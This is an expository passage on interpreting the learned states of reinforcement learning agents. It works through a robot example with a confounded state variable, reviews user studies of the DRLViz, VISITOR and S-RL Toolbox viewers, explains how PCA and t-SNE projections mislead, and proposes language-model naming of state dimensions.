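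Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes that developers need to understand an agent's inner workings, while the operators who work alongside it need to know why it made a specific decision. Operators need this explained in the terms of their own field, so that they can judge when to trust the agent, when to take over and when to give it further advice. He argues that detailed numerical displays can't serve this purpose, even in visual form.

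Vouros also distinguishes an interpretation, the content that an interpretable model provides, from an explanation, the form in which a person receives it. "The third number is 0.9" might be enough for the developer of the arena robot, but an operator would need something like "the robot slowed down because the floor is wet". To turn the first statement into the second, someone has to identify what the number represents and show that the policy uses it.

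### Inspecting the robot's state

Suppose the target is always in the north-east corner of the arena, and an autoencoder turns each image into a state of three numbers. The developer has 10,000 images and their rewards. The robot's position needs only two numbers, so she wants to know what else the state contains.

1. She plots the states as points in three dimensions.
2. She colours each point by its reward. There is only one target, so she expects one group of rewarded points. Instead she finds two, one above the other along the third axis.
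3. She selects a point in each group and views its observation. Both images show the robot on the target, but only one has a strip of daylight across the floor.
4. She moves the slider for the third number. In the decoded image, the strip fades in and out while the robot stays where it is.
5. She forms the hypothesis that the third number measures daylight. This makes sense for an autoencoder, because the strip covers many pixels.

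She might dismiss the number as a distractor, but the assistant who looks after the arena recognizes the strip. It comes from the door, which he props open to dry the floor after mopping. The robot's wheels slip on a wet floor, so the third number may carry information the robot needs.

The developer now has two hypotheses to test.

| Door | Floor | Third number if it follows the light | Third number if it follows the water | In the training data? |
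|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Wet | High | High | Yes |
| Open | Dry | High | Low | No |
| Closed | Wet | Low | High | No |
| Closed | Dry | Low | Low | Yes |

In the training data, the door is open exactly when the floor is wet, so no plot of these images can show whether the number follows the wetness or the light. The developer has to record new images of a wet floor with the door closed and a dry floor with the door open. If the number follows the light, the encoder will give wet and dry floors the same value whenever the door is closed. She would still have to change the number and watch the robot to learn whether the policy uses it.

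In this example, the developer supplies the encoder, the recordings, the knowledge of how the loss works, and the tests. The assistant names the strip and explains why it coincides with slipping wheels. He also knows that mistaking a wet floor for a dry one is the worse error, because the robot may hit a wall, whereas creeping across a dry floor wastes time. The developer should therefore test the closed door first.

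Domain experts can't always put their knowledge into words. Vouros gives the example of tying shoelaces, which is much easier to demonstrate than to describe. An expert who can't name a factor may still be able to group images that belong together, and the developer can compare these groups with the learned state.

### Viewers and the people who tested them

The viewer that Raffin and colleagues built for the S-RL Toolbox supports the plotting, colouring, selection and sliders used in this inspection. It also shows, on a live plot, where the current image lies among the learned states as a simulated robot moves. For models without a decoder, moving a slider retrieves the image whose state is nearest to the chosen values. That image is real, but it may differ from the previous one in several ways at once, so a person who moves the slider for the robot's position might also see the daylight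 change.

Using the live plot, Raffin and colleagues noticed that the states learned by autoencoders could jump even when the reconstruction error was low. They say these jumps hinder reinforcement learning, though they don't report an experiment that isolates the effect. They define the qualitative evaluation of a state as its "perceived utility", but report no study of how useful other people found it.

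Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) tested their viewer, *DRLViz*, on only three people other than themselves. It shows the memory of an agent in the game Doom that has to collect green armour, red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere in that order, and dies if it collects one out of order. The memory consists of 128 numbers from a recurrent network trained together with the policy, not with one of the four families of loss. The viewer draws it as a heat map with a row for each number and a column for each time step, using blue for negative values and orange for positive ones. Other panels show the agent's view, path and action probabilities, and a t-SNE plot of the memory.

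The three participants were experienced reinforcement learning researchers. One had designed the agent and the task and was the main collaborator on the viewer, so his opinion was not independent. After a ten-minute demonstration, each participant explored recordings for 35 minutes while explaining his thoughts, then completed a questionnaire and discussed the viewer.

A label that fits one episode can fail in the next. One expert found a number that was negative until the green armour came into view and positive afterwards, and took it as a record of having seen the green armour. That episode had begun with the red armour in view. Another began with no armour in view, and the number started near zero. In a third, the green armour was visible from the start and the number was positive throughout. He decided that the number recorded whether the agent had seen any armour, then added that it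 also recorded whether the agent had collected the green one.

The agent's designer interpreted two other numbers as a record that the agent had collected the health pack. But these numbers became active four steps before the agent collected it, so they may instead indicate that the agent was about to collect it. The experts concluded that the agent pursues one item at a time and remembers only which items it has collected. This is hard to reconcile with two of the experts' labels, which were for items the agent had only seen.

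Jaunet and colleagues say that the viewer can't confirm or refute such hypotheses, so researchers have to test them by other means. They ran one such experiment on an agent with 512 memory numbers and a simpler task. When they kept only the more active half of the memory, the agent collected 37.9 health packs per episode, compared with 37.6 with the full memory, so it evidently didn't need the other half. However, they give no result for keeping a random half, so the experiment doesn't show that the more active numbers are the ones that matter.

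For *VISITOR*, Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) first asked reinforcement learning experts how they normally examine an agent. The experts relied mainly on reward curves and videos, and expected little from looking at individual values inside a network. VISITOR therefore shows similarities between whole situations. It uses UMAP, a projection method like t-SNE, to place the observations from many episodes on one map. A second map shows the network's activations. If two clearly different situations land in the same place on the second map, the agent may not be able to tell them apart.

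Six experts tried the first version, and four tried the revised second version. Two of those four were new, so eight people took part in total. They had about 20 minutes for each of three tasks: explaining how an agent played Breakout, describing how an agent's play of Seaquest changed during training, and comparing two agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. Not everyone completed every task.

| What the experts had to find | Experts who found it |
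|---|---|
| Breakout: critical events, such as the ball breaking through the wall | 8 of 8 |
| Breakout: balls that the paddle narrowly missed | 6 of 8 |
| Breakout: a fix for some of these misses, which was to always choose the most probable action | 6 of 8 |
| Seaquest: the skill of refilling oxygen, which only the more advanced agents had | 4 of 5 |
| Seaquest: the need to collect divers before refilling | 2 of 5 |
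| Ms. Pac-Man: why the agents stopped collecting reward | 6 of 6 |

The study had no comparison group that used only videos and reward curves, so these results don't show how much the maps contributed. In the first round, the experts quickly became comfortable with the reward curve and the images but often neglected the map, which they found hard to interpret and sometimes overwhelming. The map did help in Seaquest, where two experts first noticed the refilling on it. Although nobody had assigned meanings to its axes in advance, vertical position roughly matched the agent's vertical position in the game, and horizontal position followed the agent's prediction of future reward.

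Metz and colleagues responded by simplifying the views and making the labels clearer. The average rating for comparing agents rose from 4.4 to 6.0 out of 7, but only two people contributed to the second average, and neither had contributed to the first.

### How a projection can mislead

All three viewers have to reduce long vectors to two or three dimensions. For states with more than three dimensions, the Toolbox uses principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the states vary most. Those may not be the directions that matter.

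For example, suppose an encoder stores the robot's coordinates as numbers between -1 and 1, the target's as numbers between -2 and 2, and the flickering screen as -1.5 or 1.5. If all five numbers vary independently and the positions are spread evenly, their variances are 0.33, 0.33, 1.33, 1.33 and 2.25. A three-dimensional plot would show the screen and the target and preserve 88% of the variance, but it would leave out the robot. The developer might then wrongly conclude that the encoder had not stored the robot's position.

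A two-dimensional plot can't preserve every neighbourhood, even when the state is ideal and consists of just four numbers, the grid coordinates of the robot and the target. A typical state has eight nearest neighbours, because each coordinate can go up or down by one. All eight are one step from the original state and at least 1.41 steps from each other. At most four points can be arranged this way in two dimensions, so any plot has to distort some of these distances.

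For each state $s_i$, t-SNE first computes how strongly every other state $s_j$ counts as a neighbour:

$$p_{j \mid i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert s_i - s_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\lVert s_i - s_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

It chooses the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each state so that all states have about the same effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity, which the user sets. It then moves points on the page until their neighbours match these values as well as possible.

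The size of a group in the plot therefore means little. Suppose the states form two widely separated groups, and the second is a copy of the first enlarged ten times. The widths in the second group are also ten times larger, so the values of $p_{j \mid i}$ are the same, and t-SNE tends to draw both groups at the same size. A robot that explored the whole floor in one lighting condition and a single corner in another could produce two groups that look equally large.

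The distance between groups is just as unreliable. A state ten widths away contributes $e^{-50}$ to the formula, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, and one a hundred widths away contributes even less. Both are practically zero, so t-SNE does almost nothing to preserve which of two distant groups is further away. With a low perplexity, it can also split one evenly spread group into several clumps.

t-SNE uses only the distances between states, so its plots can't show whether each number in a learned state follows one factor or mixes several. The axes of the plots also have no fixed meaning.

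Some groups reflect little more than the passage of time. One expert in the DRLViz study selected a group of points that turned out to be a continuous stretch of an episode, from the beginning until the green armour came into view. He interpreted it as the period when the agent was trying to collect that armour. He may be right, but if the agent's memory changes gradually, consecutive steps will be close together whatever the agent is doing. Finding the same boundary in many episodes would be stronger evidence. In VISITOR, the algorithm that suggests groups takes time into account, so continuity in time is not independent evidence that a group is meaningful.

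DRLViz can also sort the rows of its heat map with a one-dimensional t-SNE projection, but two of the three experts found this hard to understand. The projection uses absolute values, so a number that switches from -0.8 to 0.8 looks the same as one that stays at 0.8. The number that changed sign when the green armour appeared could end up beside numbers that never responded to it. All three experts rated the two-dimensional t-SNE plot as the most useful view, mainly as a starting point.

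To check a group of points, a developer can repeat the projection with different perplexities and random starting layouts, then measure distances in the original state. Metz and colleagues point out that their map can't show situations the agent has never visited, so a blank area on it may be due to how the data was collected.

### Testing explanations on laypeople

Heuillet and colleagues describe three levels for evaluating an explanation, which they take from Doshi-Velez and Kim. Domain experts use the explanation in a real task at the first level, and laypeople use it in a simplified task at the second. The third level replaces people with a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree. KNN-MSE is a proxy in this sense. Heuillet and colleagues say proxies work best when someone has already tested the type of model on people.

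None of the three viewers has been tested this way with laypeople. The Toolbox paper has no user study, and the participants in the other two evaluations all worked in reinforcement learning or machine learning research. Metz and colleagues say it would be interesting to find out whether engineers with only basic knowledge of reinforcement learning could benefit from VISITOR.

The 2020 survey includes user studies of other explanations. People who received causal explanations of a game-playing agent predicted its behaviour better and rated the explanations more highly than people who received none, but they did not trust the agent significantly more. In the Frogger study, no way of choosing highlights suited every agent. Showing all aspects of an agent's behaviour could confuse people, because they saw its best and worst moments one after another. A viewer that displays everything in a learned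 state might cause similar confusion.

A study of the arena robot could ask people to predict its next move, which Heuillet and colleagues list as one way to test a person's understanding of an agent. One group would watch videos of the robot, and another would also see its learned state, labeled with the names that the developer and the assistant had agreed on. Random guessing among the four possible actions would be correct 25% of the time. The video-only group is essential because people may predict the robot well just from watching it. The best test cases would be unusual ones, such as an open door and a dry floor, where knowing what the third number tracks should help.

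### Letting a language model suggest the names

Naming dozens of numbers by hand takes a long time. The fixed rules that Ahmed and colleagues used for robot policies can only assign names from a prepared list, but a language model that accepts images could suggest names without one. For each number in the state, a developer would give the model the 20 images with the highest values and the 20 with the lowest, and ask what distinguishes the two sets.

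She could check a name by giving the model new images and asking it to predict, from the name alone, whether the number is high or low. Half of the new images should have high values, because if only 5% did, a model that always answered "low" would be right 95% of the time. She should also repeat the procedure with images assigned to the two sets at random, because a language model may find a plausible difference between any two sets of images.

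A wrong name can pass both checks. If the third number actually tracks the water on the floor, the language model would still suggest "daylight" based on the strip of daylight in one set of images. That name would predict the number correctly in every new image from the same recordings, because the door was open whenever the floor was wet. Images of a wet floor with the door closed would reveal the mistake, but the developer would have no reason to record them unless someone had told her why the door was open.
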